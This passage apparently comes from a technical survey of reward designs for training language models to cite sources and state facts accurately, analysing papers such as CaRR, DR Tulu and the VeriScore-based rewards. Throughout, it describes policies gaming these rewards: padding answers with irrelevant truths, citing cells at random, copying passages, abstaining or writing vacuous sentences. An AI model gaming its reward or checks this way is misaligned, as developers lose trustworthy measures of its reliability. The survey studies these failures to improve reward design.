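With tables, a citation can point to a single cell. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *RSAT*, trained small models to answer questions about tables in steps, each with the row and column of the cells it relies on. The GRPO reward is

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+0.3\,R_{\text{valid}}+0.5\,R_{\text{support}}+0.2\,R_{\text{few}}+R_{\text{format}}.$$

- $R_{\text{answer}}$ measures word overlap with the correct answer.
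- $R_{\text{valid}}$ is the share of cited cells that exist in the table.
- $R_{\text{support}}$ is the average probability, according to a small entailment model, that the values in a step's cited cells support the step.
- $R_{\text{few}}$ is 1 for steps that cite up to three cells and falls steadily to 0 at eight.
- $R_{\text{format}}$ is −1 if a program can't read the output, and 0 otherwise.

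The reward includes a term for citing few cells because a step could otherwise cite the whole table. Some cell would then probably support the step, but a reader wouldn't know where to look. In one example, a step cited 15 cells across five rows before reinforcement learning, while the fully trained model cited one cell per step. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy removed the term, models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two. The extra citations didn't raise the models' support scores, which fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.95 for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) and from 0.97 to 0.90 for Llama 3 (8 billion).

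The experiment also shows that a cited cell can exist without supporting the claim. After fine-tuning on example answers, about 99 percent of the cited cells existed, but the average support score was only 0.22. Full training raised the score to 0.83. Without the support reward, it fell to 0.12 for the Qwen model and 0.03 for the Llama model. Both models still produced tidy answers that cited real cells, but they chose the cells essentially at random.

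The same entailment model supplied the reward and measured the result, and no people checked the citations. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy acknowledge this problem but argue that the collapse without the support reward is evidence against gaming. A policy that had only learned to score well on this entailment model would show the same collapse, so it isn't evidence against gaming. They also point out that answers became more accurate during reinforcement learning. But the Qwen model's answers were slightly more accurate without the support reward (0.635 against 0.619), so that gain doesn't show that the support reward worked as intended.

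### Chains of evidence for search agents

Search agents, models that look things up on the web over many steps, often train on puzzle-like questions that give several clues to a short answer. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an agent can earn full reward by guessing or by checking only a few clues. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) add citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR), which depend on how many clues the agent has established.

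Consider an invented question: in which city did two governments sign the treaty whose chief negotiator later won a prize founded by a shipbuilder? Before training, a language model splits the question into facts, with placeholders for the things the agent has to find:

1. The governments signed treaty T in city C.
2. Person P led the negotiations for treaty T.
3. Person P later won prize Z.
4. A shipbuilder founded prize Z.

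After the agent answers, a judge model checks whether the response names everything a fact refers to and whether the cited pages support the fact with those names filled in. A program then checks which supported facts connect to the final answer, moving from one fact to the next through the people and things they share.

Suppose the agent names Geneva, the treaty, the negotiator and the prize, but the pages it cites support only facts 1, 3 and 4. Without fact 2, nothing links the negotiator to the treaty, so only fact 1 connects to Geneva and the agent scores 1 out of 4. If the reward counted every supported fact, an agent could name any winner of any prize founded by a shipbuilder and get credit for two facts.

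A wrong answer earns nothing. A right one earns

$$0.7+0.3\times\frac{\text{its share of connected facts}}{\text{the highest share in its group}}.$$

The agent in the example earns a reward of 0.775 if another answer in the group connects all four facts, and the full 1 if no other answer connects more than one.

The judge compares each fact with all the cited pages together, up to 20. This shows whether the agent found evidence, but it doesn't penalize a citation attached to the wrong sentence. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 164 of the judge's verdicts on facts and agreed with 95.1 percent.

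They compared the combined reward with a reward for the right answer alone. The results for a 30-billion-parameter agent on four tests of difficult web research were:

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 20.5% | 24.7% | 54.3% | 50.8% |
| Reward for the answer only | 18.9% | 26.1% | 52.0% | 51.1% |
| Reward for the answer and cited facts | 24.8% | 33.3% | 57.7% | 56.3% |

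In this comparison, the combined reward led by an average of 6.0 points when agents could read and write twice as much text as during training, and by 2.6 points at the training length. Zhang and colleagues found that the agent trained only on answers tended to settle for an answer that fit the last few clues, without checking the rest. That works when there is little room to search, but it makes poor use of extra room.

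They also counted facts on BrowseComp questions that all three versions had answered correctly. The questions contained 10.1 facts on average. Training on answers alone reduced the number of supported facts from 6.2 to 5.3, while the combined reward raised it to 6.6. So a reward for correct answers made the agent's evidence worse even when its answers were right. Under the combined reward, the agent still connected only 5.2 of the 10.1 facts to its answer.

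Dropping the connection rule lowered a 4-billion-parameter agent's score on every test, for example from 54.0 to 47.7 percent on xbench-DeepSearch. Rewarding cited facts even when the answer was wrong lowered the agent's xbench-DeepSearch score to 40.3 percent, below the 44.3 percent it scored before reinforcement learning. In a group with few right answers, a well-cited wrong answer can score above average, and GRPO then reinforces it.

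CaRR depends on questions that spell out the facts to establish. A request to explain why a treaty failed contains no such list.

### Citation rewards in research agents

Agents that write long reports need a reward that works without a fixed answer. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to write such reports. Its main reward comes from rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question after a web search and adds to during training. A smaller reward for citations includes the share that point to something the agent retrieved and a support score for each claim.

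To compute the support score, a judge model rates how well the cited text supports the claim: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. It also rates the cited text 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it isn't. The claim's score is the F1 of the two ratings. A claim without a citation scores 1 if it doesn't need one and 0 if it does.

Partial credit is risky when a claim contains an invented detail. Suppose the agent writes "The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva on 14 March 1987" and cites a passage that gives only the place and the decade. The claim scores 0.67 if the judge calls it partially supported, but it would fail the strict test of Huang and colleagues. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes another research agent, publishes its judge's instructions, which are even more lenient. A statement counts as fully supported if most of its information has support, and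 as partially supported if "a small portion is not mentioned". A sentence with an invented date could therefore still earn credit, because the date is usually a small portion of the sentence.

The citation reward may not have contributed much to the agent's overall results. Shao and colleagues used it only for the first 650 steps of the main run. When they continued one run both with and without it, overall performance was similar, and they concluded that the rubrics produced the gains. But overall performance also depends on much besides citation quality, so the citations could still have differed.

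Later projects vary the mixture. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), citations determine 15 percent of the reward for a report. Of that, 40 percent depends on whether references match something the agent found, and 60 percent on whether they support the claims. A report whose references all exist but support nothing would therefore lose only 0.09 of a total reward of 1 for its citations. The support score combines how well a claim's sources jointly support it with the share of them that support it individually. If the judge applies this strictly, the sentence about both parliaments could score zero, because neither passage is enough alone.

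*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) studies agents that write peer reviews and replies to them. It penalizes an agent that averages more than 3.5 citations per source. Like the penalty for citing many table cells, this limits citation stuffing.

Some projects don't need a support checker because they use citations with a known correct answer. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that reads a passage from a published paper with one citation removed and searches for the missing work. The model gets a reward only for finding the paper that was originally cited, even if another paper supports the passage equally well. In *MCite-RL* (2026), the citation is a region of an image, and the reward depends on how closely it overlaps the correct region.

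### Citations added after the answer

A cited document can exist and support a sentence even if the model didn't use it to write that sentence. For example, a model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then search its documents for one that agrees. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the model received the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

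The researchers looked for signs of post-rationalization in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. They had it answer questions with citations. Then they added a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document where it made no sense, and had the model answer again. In the treaty example, this would mean adding "Geneva" to the end of a passage about fishing quotas. If the model cites that passage for the place of signing, it has probably just matched the word.

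When the altered document was random, the model cited it for the phrase in 12 percent of cases. The rate was 57 percent for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 percent for documents it had cited for something else. These figures show that the model often picks citations by shallow matching. They don't show that the answers came from memory, because the model could have taken the phrase from the document it originally cited and then added the altered one. The experiment also covers only one model.

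Huang and colleagues found a clearer case among their model's errors after training. When explaining spin in quantum mechanics, the model described particles as being in a "spin up" or "spin down" state. None of the five passages mentioned these states, but the model cited two of the passages anyway. The support reward penalizes this, but it would have given the same behavior full reward if one of the passages had happened to describe the states.

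The rewards in this section compare the finished text with its sources or with a known correct citation. None of them tests where the answer came from. CaRR comes closest, because it requires the agent to cite pages it saw during its search, but the agent may have settled on the answer before it saw them.

Wallat and colleagues suggest that if the relevant information in a cited document changes, the statement or the evidence behind it should change too. To use this condition in a reward, a developer could replace "Geneva" with "Vienna" in passage 1 and sample a new answer. If the policy still writes "Geneva" and cites passage 1, it isn't relying on the passage. The test would require at least one extra answer for each citation it checks. It would also have to accept "Geneva" without that citation, because otherwise it would train the policy to repeat whatever a document contains.

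For a reader checking one date, it matters little whether the model found the supporting passage before or after choosing its answer, but the order matters more when sources disagree. A policy that chooses the date 14 March 1987 before searching can cite the one page that gives this date and ignore three that give another. A reward that checks only the cited page will give it full credit.

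## Rewards computed claim by claim during reinforcement learning

A model that answers from memory has no passages to cite, but a developer can still split each sampled answer into claims, check them against the web during training, and turn the verdicts into a reward. The obvious reward is support precision, the share of claims found to be supported, but a policy can raise it without becoming more reliable.

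An answer about the treaty that makes ten claims, six of them supported, has a precision of 0.6. Deleting the four unsupported claims raises that to 1, which is what the developer wants. Deleting everything except "the governments signed the agreement in Geneva" also raises it to 1. The policy can also keep the four unsupported claims and add ten supported statements such as "Geneva is in Switzerland", which raises precision to 16 out of 20, or 0.8. As an extreme case, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe a model that would get a very high score by reciting the same accurate Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

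### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Their reward, developed at Meta, adds a term against each shortcut:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu W.$$

$F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the total number of claims. $W$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to a reference model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. The second term rewards detail, though each further claim adds less than the one before. The third term protects relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

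Consider three answers to a question about the treaty, with $\mu=0.1$, and suppose the judge prefers only the second to the reference answer.

| Answer | $F/(T+1)$ | Reward, $\lambda=0$ | Reward, $\lambda=0.01$ | Reward, $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supported claim | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.569 |
| Six supported claims about the treaty | 0.857 | 0.957 | 0.977 | 1.152 |
| The same six plus ten general truths | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.970 | 1.224 |

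The ten general truths add 0.084 to the first term, slightly less than the 0.1 that the answer loses by no longer beating the reference. The six-claim answer therefore stays ahead when detail has little weight, but at $\lambda=0.1$ the padded answer overtakes it. Padding raises the score more when an answer contains errors. In the ten-claim draft with four inventions, the same ten truths raise the first term from 0.545 to 0.762, more than twice the 0.1 that the judge's preference adds.

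Computing $F$ and $T$ for every sampled answer requires the faster version of VeriScore. The original version extracts claims one sentence at a time. The faster version sends all sentences to the extraction model at once, starts each web search without waiting for the previous one to finish, and verifies the claims together. It needs eight copies of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) on 32 GPUs, in addition to the 40 GPUs that train and run the policy.

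Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used 7,000 questions that Llama 4 had written in imitation of real users' requests and of existing fact-seeking prompts. On 3,000 of them, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) wrote ten answers each, with its reasoning, and learned to imitate the most precise one. The other 4,000 served for GRPO or, as a baseline, DPO. These are the averages over six benchmarks:

| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
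|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Imitation only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GRPO also halved the number of unsupported claims, from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. DPO reached almost the same precision but made the answers worse overall. The DPO pairs ignored relevance while the GRPO reward included it, so the results don't isolate the effect of the algorithm. Using only the precision term in the GRPO reward gave a win rate of 43.5 percent, so the relevance term accounts for about two thirds of GRPO's lead in win rate over DPO.

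For the final evaluation, the team used the original VeriScore with different models and replaced the small Llama judge used in training with GPT-4o. The gains are therefore less likely to come from one model's quirks. But both versions of VeriScore search and verify in the same way, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, and no people checked the answers.

### Why the answers gained detail

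The team also trained versions with parts of the reward switched off:

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
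| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail raised precision by almost five points, even though every extra claim is another chance to be wrong, but the win rate fell to 36.9 percent. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues read the answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term largely fixed this and raised the win rate to 51.8 percent, but precision fell by 7.4 points. The problem came back when detail was weighted heavily, as it did in the table of three answers.

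The first row is also surprising because supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, though a reward for precision alone should encourage the policy to say less. The 1 in the denominator is a likely cause. Because of it, one correct claim earns 0.5 while twenty earn 0.95, so the formula favors longer answers even when $\lambda$ is 0. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) make this point about the reward in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*.

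It is true, but the effect is too small to explain the growth. Suppose the policy adds a claim that has probability $p$ of passing the check. The expected value of the first term rises if

$$p>\frac{F}{T+1}.$$

With ordinary precision, the condition would be $p>F/T$. For an answer with a single correct claim, the extra 1 in the denominator makes a big difference, lowering the threshold for a second claim from 100 to 50 percent. But after the imitation stage, the model averaged 17.5 supported claims out of roughly 31, so the threshold drops only from about 56 to 54 percent.

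A better explanation, suggested by the inequality, is that any claim more reliable than the answer's average raises the score. Adding ten claims that each pass 95 percent of the time would raise the first term from 0.54 to 0.64, and ordinary precision would rise by nearly as much. A policy whose answers are 44 percent wrong can gain more from adding safe claims than one whose answers are already accurate. Some of the additions may have been useful facts the model recalled through longer reasoning, but a win rate of 43.5 percent suggests that many weren't. A run with $F/T$ as the reward would test this explanation directly.

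The main model uses $\lambda=0$ and $\mu=0.1$, so the detail term doesn't affect its results. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider $\lambda=0.01$ a reasonable choice for a developer who wants more detail.

### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues replaced claim-by-claim scoring with a single yes-or-no check. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a verifying model finds no contradiction between the answer and the collected web pages, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no terms for length, detail or relevance, so the method relies on the KL penalty to keep answers useful. Training runs two to four times as fast as with VeriScore because the verifier processes each answer only once.

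The results for Qwen3-8B were:

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| GRPO, judge model's rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

AlpacaEval is a general test of answer quality. The judge's rating, from 0 to 10, represents an ordinary reward, and training on it made long answers slightly less accurate. The same happened with the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose rate rose from 66.2 to 68.1 percent. In one published example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1, so a policy can earn more reward from such a judge by elaborating than by getting a fact right.

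The binary reward's advantage over VeriScore comes from biographies and short questions. On WildHallucinations, the other test of long answers, the two rewards scored about the same, at 29.2 and 29.5 percent. The paper also mentions no relevance term in its VeriScore baseline. That makes the baseline similar to the precision-only version of Llama 3.1, which also lost quality, so the experiment doesn't show that the binary reward beats the full three-part reward.

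On biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy therefore produced about 16 fewer wrong claims per biography.

All-or-nothing scoring encourages a policy to make fewer claims. If each claim is 95 percent likely to be right, and errors are independent, an answer with 30 claims is entirely right only 21 percent of the time, while one with 14 claims is entirely right 49 percent of the time. An extra claim can never improve these odds. Adding one that is 99 percent reliable lowers the expected reward by 1 percent, and adding one that is only 50 percent reliable, such as a half-remembered date, halves it. Under a precision reward, the same half-remembered date would lower the expected score of a 30-claim answer by only about 1.5 points. All-or-nothing scoring therefore gives the policy a much stronger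 incentive to drop its least certain claims.

The KL penalty is meant to stop the policy from dropping everything else too. If the penalty is light and the reward can only be 0 or 1, the best policy almost never gives a failing answer and keeps the passing ones in their original proportions. Suppose the original model answers an obscure question wrongly 90 percent of the time, answers correctly 2 percent of the time, and abstains 8 percent of the time. Abstaining passes because it contradicts nothing. After training, the model would abstain 80 percent of the time and answer correctly 20 percent of the time. If it originally answered correctly 90 percent of the time, abstained 8 percent of the time, and was wrong 2 percent of the time, it would still abstain only about 8 percent of the time.

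This pattern also held on PopQA, a test of short questions, often about obscure people and things. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2 percent of questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2 to 26.8 percent of all questions, while right answers fell only from about 20 to 18 percent. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 20.2 percent before training, so training hadn't erased the facts from the model.

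Training does not always follow this calculation. A verifier that sometimes wrongly flags contradictions will do so more often in a long answer, and a weak KL penalty lets such small differences dominate training. In one test, the policy collapsed into short, uninformative answers with a KL weight of 0.001 but not with 0.003. The main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without collapsing, and the main Qwen3-4B run used 0.003, so developers may have to find a safe value for each model by trial.

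Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training early if any utility benchmark fell by more than 10 percent. That is sensible for deployment, but it means that the model kept its skills partly because of when training stopped. The VeriScore baseline still lost more than a fifth of its AlpacaEval score, so the rule evidently didn't protect it in the same way.

Making the reward binary doesn't by itself produce these benefits. When the team gave a reward of 1 to every answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, quality still fell, perhaps because that rule lets half the claims fail. A factuality rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier also did worse, because the policy learned which styles the verifier rated highly. The strict version, however, may give the policy nothing to learn from. If 70 percent of claims pass, an answer with 30 claims passes about once in 44,000 attempts. GRPO gets no signal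 from a group in which every answer fails, so on hard topics the policy can learn only from answers that are short, cautious or full of claims that the pages don't mention.

### When all-or-nothing scoring removes too much

In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version in which a single unsupported sentence fails an answer. They also measured coverage with a checklist of required and optional points for each question. A third version of each model added small bonuses, adapted from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, for detail and for beating a reference answer.

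| Model and reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| All-or-nothing plus bonuses | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before training | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 51.2% | 16.3% | 8.6 |
| All-or-nothing plus bonuses | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |

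Both models wrote answers without unsupported sentences much more often, but they covered less of what the questions asked for. A rough calculation suggests that shorter answers could account for much of the improvement. If every sentence kept the same independent chance of being supported, cutting Qwen's answers from 16.0 to 11.7 sentences would raise the share of fully supported answers from 21 to 32 percent, about half of the actual gain. Cutting the Llama-based model's answers from 19.4 to 8.6 sentences would raise its share from 21 to 50 percent, almost the entire gain.

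This looks much worse than the biographies from Qwen3-8B, which kept nearly all their correct claims. The difference between the two rules could be part of the reason, since the stricter reward also penalizes true claims that the evidence doesn't mention and so teaches the policy to drop some of them. The measures also differ, because replacing an important fact with a trivial one lowers coverage but doesn't change the count of correct claims.

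The bonuses made Qwen's answers longer again but had little effect on the Llama-based model, probably because they were too small. With a weight of 0.1 on the logarithm, going from 8 supported sentences to 19 adds 0.08 to the reward, while lowering the chance of a perfect answer from 50 to 20 percent reduces the expected reward by 0.3.

Neither reward helped when the models had to write biographies from memory. The share of answers with no unsupported sentences stayed near zero, which Wang and colleagues attribute to what the models know about the people. But the behavior the models learned in training spread to unrelated tasks. Qwen's win rate in creative writing fell from 20.8 to 10.8 percent after training on the all-or-nothing reward, even though stories don't have to match any sources.

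### Moving the lookup out of the training loop

Web searches make all these rewards slow. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the lookups once, before training starts. In its method, KLCF, the base model answers each training question eight times. A program splits the answers into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims also train a small truthfulness model to score claims without looking anything up.

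In the version that worked best, the main part of the reward is

$$\tfrac14\,\text{recall}+\tfrac14\,\text{precision}+\tfrac12\,\text{truthfulness}.$$

Recall is the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly. Precision is the share it gets right of the checklist facts it addresses. Truthfulness is the average score of all the answer's claims. Suppose the checklist for the treaty has five facts, and an answer states three correctly, contradicts one and omits one. If its truthfulness is 0.8, recall is 0.6, precision is 0.75 and the weighted sum is 0.74. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality.

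Every fact on the checklist came from the base model's own answers, so the recall reward doesn't push the policy to state facts it never learned. The chosen answers that Lin and colleagues used did push the policy that way, because they were written with Wikipedia passages. The policy also gets no recall reward for a fact that the base model didn't mention in eight attempts.

The table shows how each part affects Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall are from LongWiki, a set of questions about Wikipedia topics. Recall here measures the number of supported claims, up to a cap of 32. The win rate comes from a different set, LongFact.

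| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Training on the truthfulness score alone gave the highest precision but cut recall almost in half, because the model took the shortcut of deleting claims. Adding the checklist prevented this, and the combined reward improved precision by nearly 12 points without losing recall. Win rates are a poor measure of accuracy, since training on the checklist alone earned a 95.0 percent win rate while precision fell slightly. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the combined reward raised recall from 54.8 to 70.8 percent but precision only from 54.8 to 58.0 percent.

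Computing the reward required no searches and took 2.0 seconds per answer, compared with 10.9 seconds for a parallel version of VeriScore in the same test. The preparation took about 20 hours, but a developer can reuse the checklists in later runs.

### Reading the reward from inside the model

In *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes on Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters. Probes are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labeled claims in Gemma's answers as supported or not, and the probes learned to predict these labels. One probe finds the words that make a factual claim, and another estimates whether the claim is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the policy decides in a separate context whether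 to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the quality of the retraction or correction, and these scores supply the reward.

Training thus rewards the policy for repairing claims, not for getting them right in the first draft. To find out what it gained, one has to separate the trained model from the system around it. The headline result is a 58 percent reduction in hallucinations. For every 100 hallucinations by the original model, it breaks down as follows:

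- The trained model, writing without any help, produces 90. Training alone removed 10.
- Inserting the corrections into the answer while the model is still writing prevents about 35 more, because later sentences no longer build on the error and the model becomes more careful.
- The corrections and retractions themselves resolve about 13.

Running the trained model with the monitor and inserted corrections reduces hallucinations by 58 percent, but a developer who deploys only the trained model should expect a 10 percent reduction. The original model, with the same monitor and corrections, achieved a reduction of about 31 percent without any training. Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, attributes 24.9 points of that to the effect of the corrections on later text.

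The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so the 10 percent doesn't come from saying less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9 percent of 1,000 comparisons. At test time, however, the monitor caught only 56 percent of the trained model's hallucinations. The model fixed 22 percent of those it caught, properly retracted 36 percent and mishandled the rest.

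The main attraction of using probes is their low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model so that the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing its internal activity. The policy could still have learned to use phrases that the probes overrate. Gemini's grades of the corrections improved during training, which is evidence against this, but Gemini also supplied the labels used to train the probes, so its grades are not an independent check.

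These probes and KLCF's truthfulness model both predict what a check of a claim would have found, without using evidence when they score it. A model's internal activity may reveal uncertainty when it is guessing the day of the treaty. But if the same wrong date appeared in many of its training documents, that date may look just like a correct one.

### Attempts to reproduce the gains

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, including that of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They trained that method for 400 steps, a tenth of the original number, and updated only a small set of added weights instead of the full model. The reward stayed flat. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9 percent, while the original paper reports a rise from 25.9 to 47.1 percent. On AlpacaFact, a set of fact-seeking requests, precision rose from 61.9 to 64.7 percent, compared with 60.2 to 79.7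 percent in the original. The number of supported claims fell on both datasets. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that this shorter training does not test the full method.

They also used all five methods to train Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and scored the results the same way. This reward produced the only significant gain in long answers, apart from one caused by single-sentence answers. After a filter removed irrelevant claims, the model trained with this reward had an F1@K of 0.342 on biographies, compared with 0.325 for the untrained model. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 41.6 to 23.1 percent. Reinforcement learning didn't cause that drop, since it corrected 38 of the imitation-stage model's wrong answers and made 42 of its right answers wrong.

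Amatya and colleagues confirmed that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims, so it can encourage padding. They found such claims in 36 percent of the trained model's biographies, compared with a range of 36 to 46 percent across all the models that wrote long answers. This short training run didn't make padding more common than it was with the other methods.

*Only Say What You Know* reran both 2025 rewards on five models and scored the results with VeriScore, using GPT-5. The figures are averages over five benchmarks. Recall again counts supported claims up to a cap.

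| Model | Precision: before / VeriScore reward / binary reward | Recall: before / VeriScore reward / binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 / 55.5 / 54.9 | 75.0 / 73.4 / 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 / 60.3 / 62.7 | 79.4 / 78.0 / 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 / 64.9 / 63.8 | 79.9 / 81.1 / 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 56.4 / 54.4 / 54.6 | 63.2 / 73.5 / 74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 62.9 / 63.0 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 80.6 / 81.0 |

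Precision barely changed. The Llama models gained 10 to 13 points of recall, so they stated more supported claims, but since precision stayed flat, they must have stated more unsupported ones too. For the binary reward, this is the opposite of dropping doubtful claims. The results conflict most with the earlier ones on biographies by Qwen3-8B. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that the binary reward cut the share of wrong claims from 76.2 to 45.8 percent, but in the rerun precision fell slightly, from 30.7 to 29.6 percent.

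That paper uses both rewards as baselines for its own method, Calibration-Aware Generation, so they may have received less tuning than in the original work. In this method, VeriScore labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps. The model then learns to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer by imitation instead of from a reward. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 60.2 to 70.8 percent but lowered its recall from 79.4 to 73.1 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, precision rose from 62.9 to 70.4 percent and recall from 67.7 to 79.0 percent. These figures may overstate the method's benefit because VeriScore both supplied the labels and measured the results.

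The reruns don't refute the 2025 results, since one used far less training and the other came from work on a competing method. But they show that applying these formulas isn't enough to get the published gains, which seem to depend on the amount of training, the questions and the settings. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues have released their training code and data, so another group with enough GPUs could repeat the full run.

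## How models raise the score without better grounding

A policy that receives passages along with the question can raise its support precision by copying them. Suppose the treaty passage contains the sentence "The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva in the 1980s." An answer that repeats it word for word will pass almost any check, while one in the policy's own words may fail because the policy invents a day for the signing or the checker misjudges an accurate paraphrase.

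*Copying Is Not Grounding* studies this shortcut. It counts a sentence as copied if at least half of its words fall within runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and as authored otherwise.

### Why support precision pays for copying

Let an answer have $n$ sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ are authored. The checker accepts a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the authored ones. If $\rho = n_c/n$ is the share of copied sentences, the answer's support precision is

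$$R=\frac{n_c s_c+n_a s_a}{n}=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

When $s_c$ is larger than $s_a$, the policy can raise its expected reward by replacing a sentence it wrote with a copied one, but this doesn't make its own sentences any more reliable.

The researchers measured the two rates by sampling eight answers to each question from untrained models. On ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions, the checker rejected 15.3 percent of the sentences Qwen3.5-9B authored and 4.2 percent of those it copied, so $s_a$ is 0.847 and $s_c$ is 0.958. On average, an answer would score 0.847 with no copied sentences, 0.891 with 40 percent copied, and 0.936 with 80 percent copied. On ELI5, the requests for explanations, the checker rejected 23.9 percent of authored sentences and 3.0 percent of copied ones, so copying raises the score almost twice as much there.

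The gap reflects a real difference in how often authored and copied sentences contain errors. In RAGTruth, a collection of model answers based on passages, human annotators labeled 131,087 sentences and marked errors in 12.2 percent of authored ones and 1.9 percent of copied ones. But a developer who trains on this reward usually wants the model's own sentences to become more reliable, and the reward can rise even if they don't, because the model can copy more.

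Sentences that stay close to the source are more likely to pass the checker, even when they don't count as copied. Among such uncopied sentences, the checker accepted 91.4 percent of those most similar to a passage sentence, but only 74.8 percent of the least similar third. Reranking favors copying, as training does. Picking the best-supported of eight answers increased copying for every model and question set.

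### What training did to the answers

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward in several ways and tested it on ASQA.

| Training | Exact match | Reward | Abstained | Words copied | Vacuous sentences | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 87.1 | 6.1% | 38.8% | 21.5% | 73.5 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 27.6% | 98.9 | 0.0% | 72.8% | 18.1% | 13.7 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 41.8% | 92.3 | 14.7% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 60.0 |
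| GRPO with copy penalty | 20.2% | 92.0 | 64.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 36.9 |
| DPO | 41.8% | 94.6 | 1.7% | 53.4% | 16.9% | 55.7 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 43.8% | 90.4 | 6.1% | 44.9% | 21.5% | 59.7 |

Exact match is the share of the reference answers, such as a name or a year, that appear in the model's answer. A sentence is vacuous if the question alone supports it. If the question is "Where and when did the two governments sign their treaty?", the sentence "Both governments signed a treaty" passes the check but gives the reader no new information. The table shows vacuous sentences as a share of supported authored sentences.

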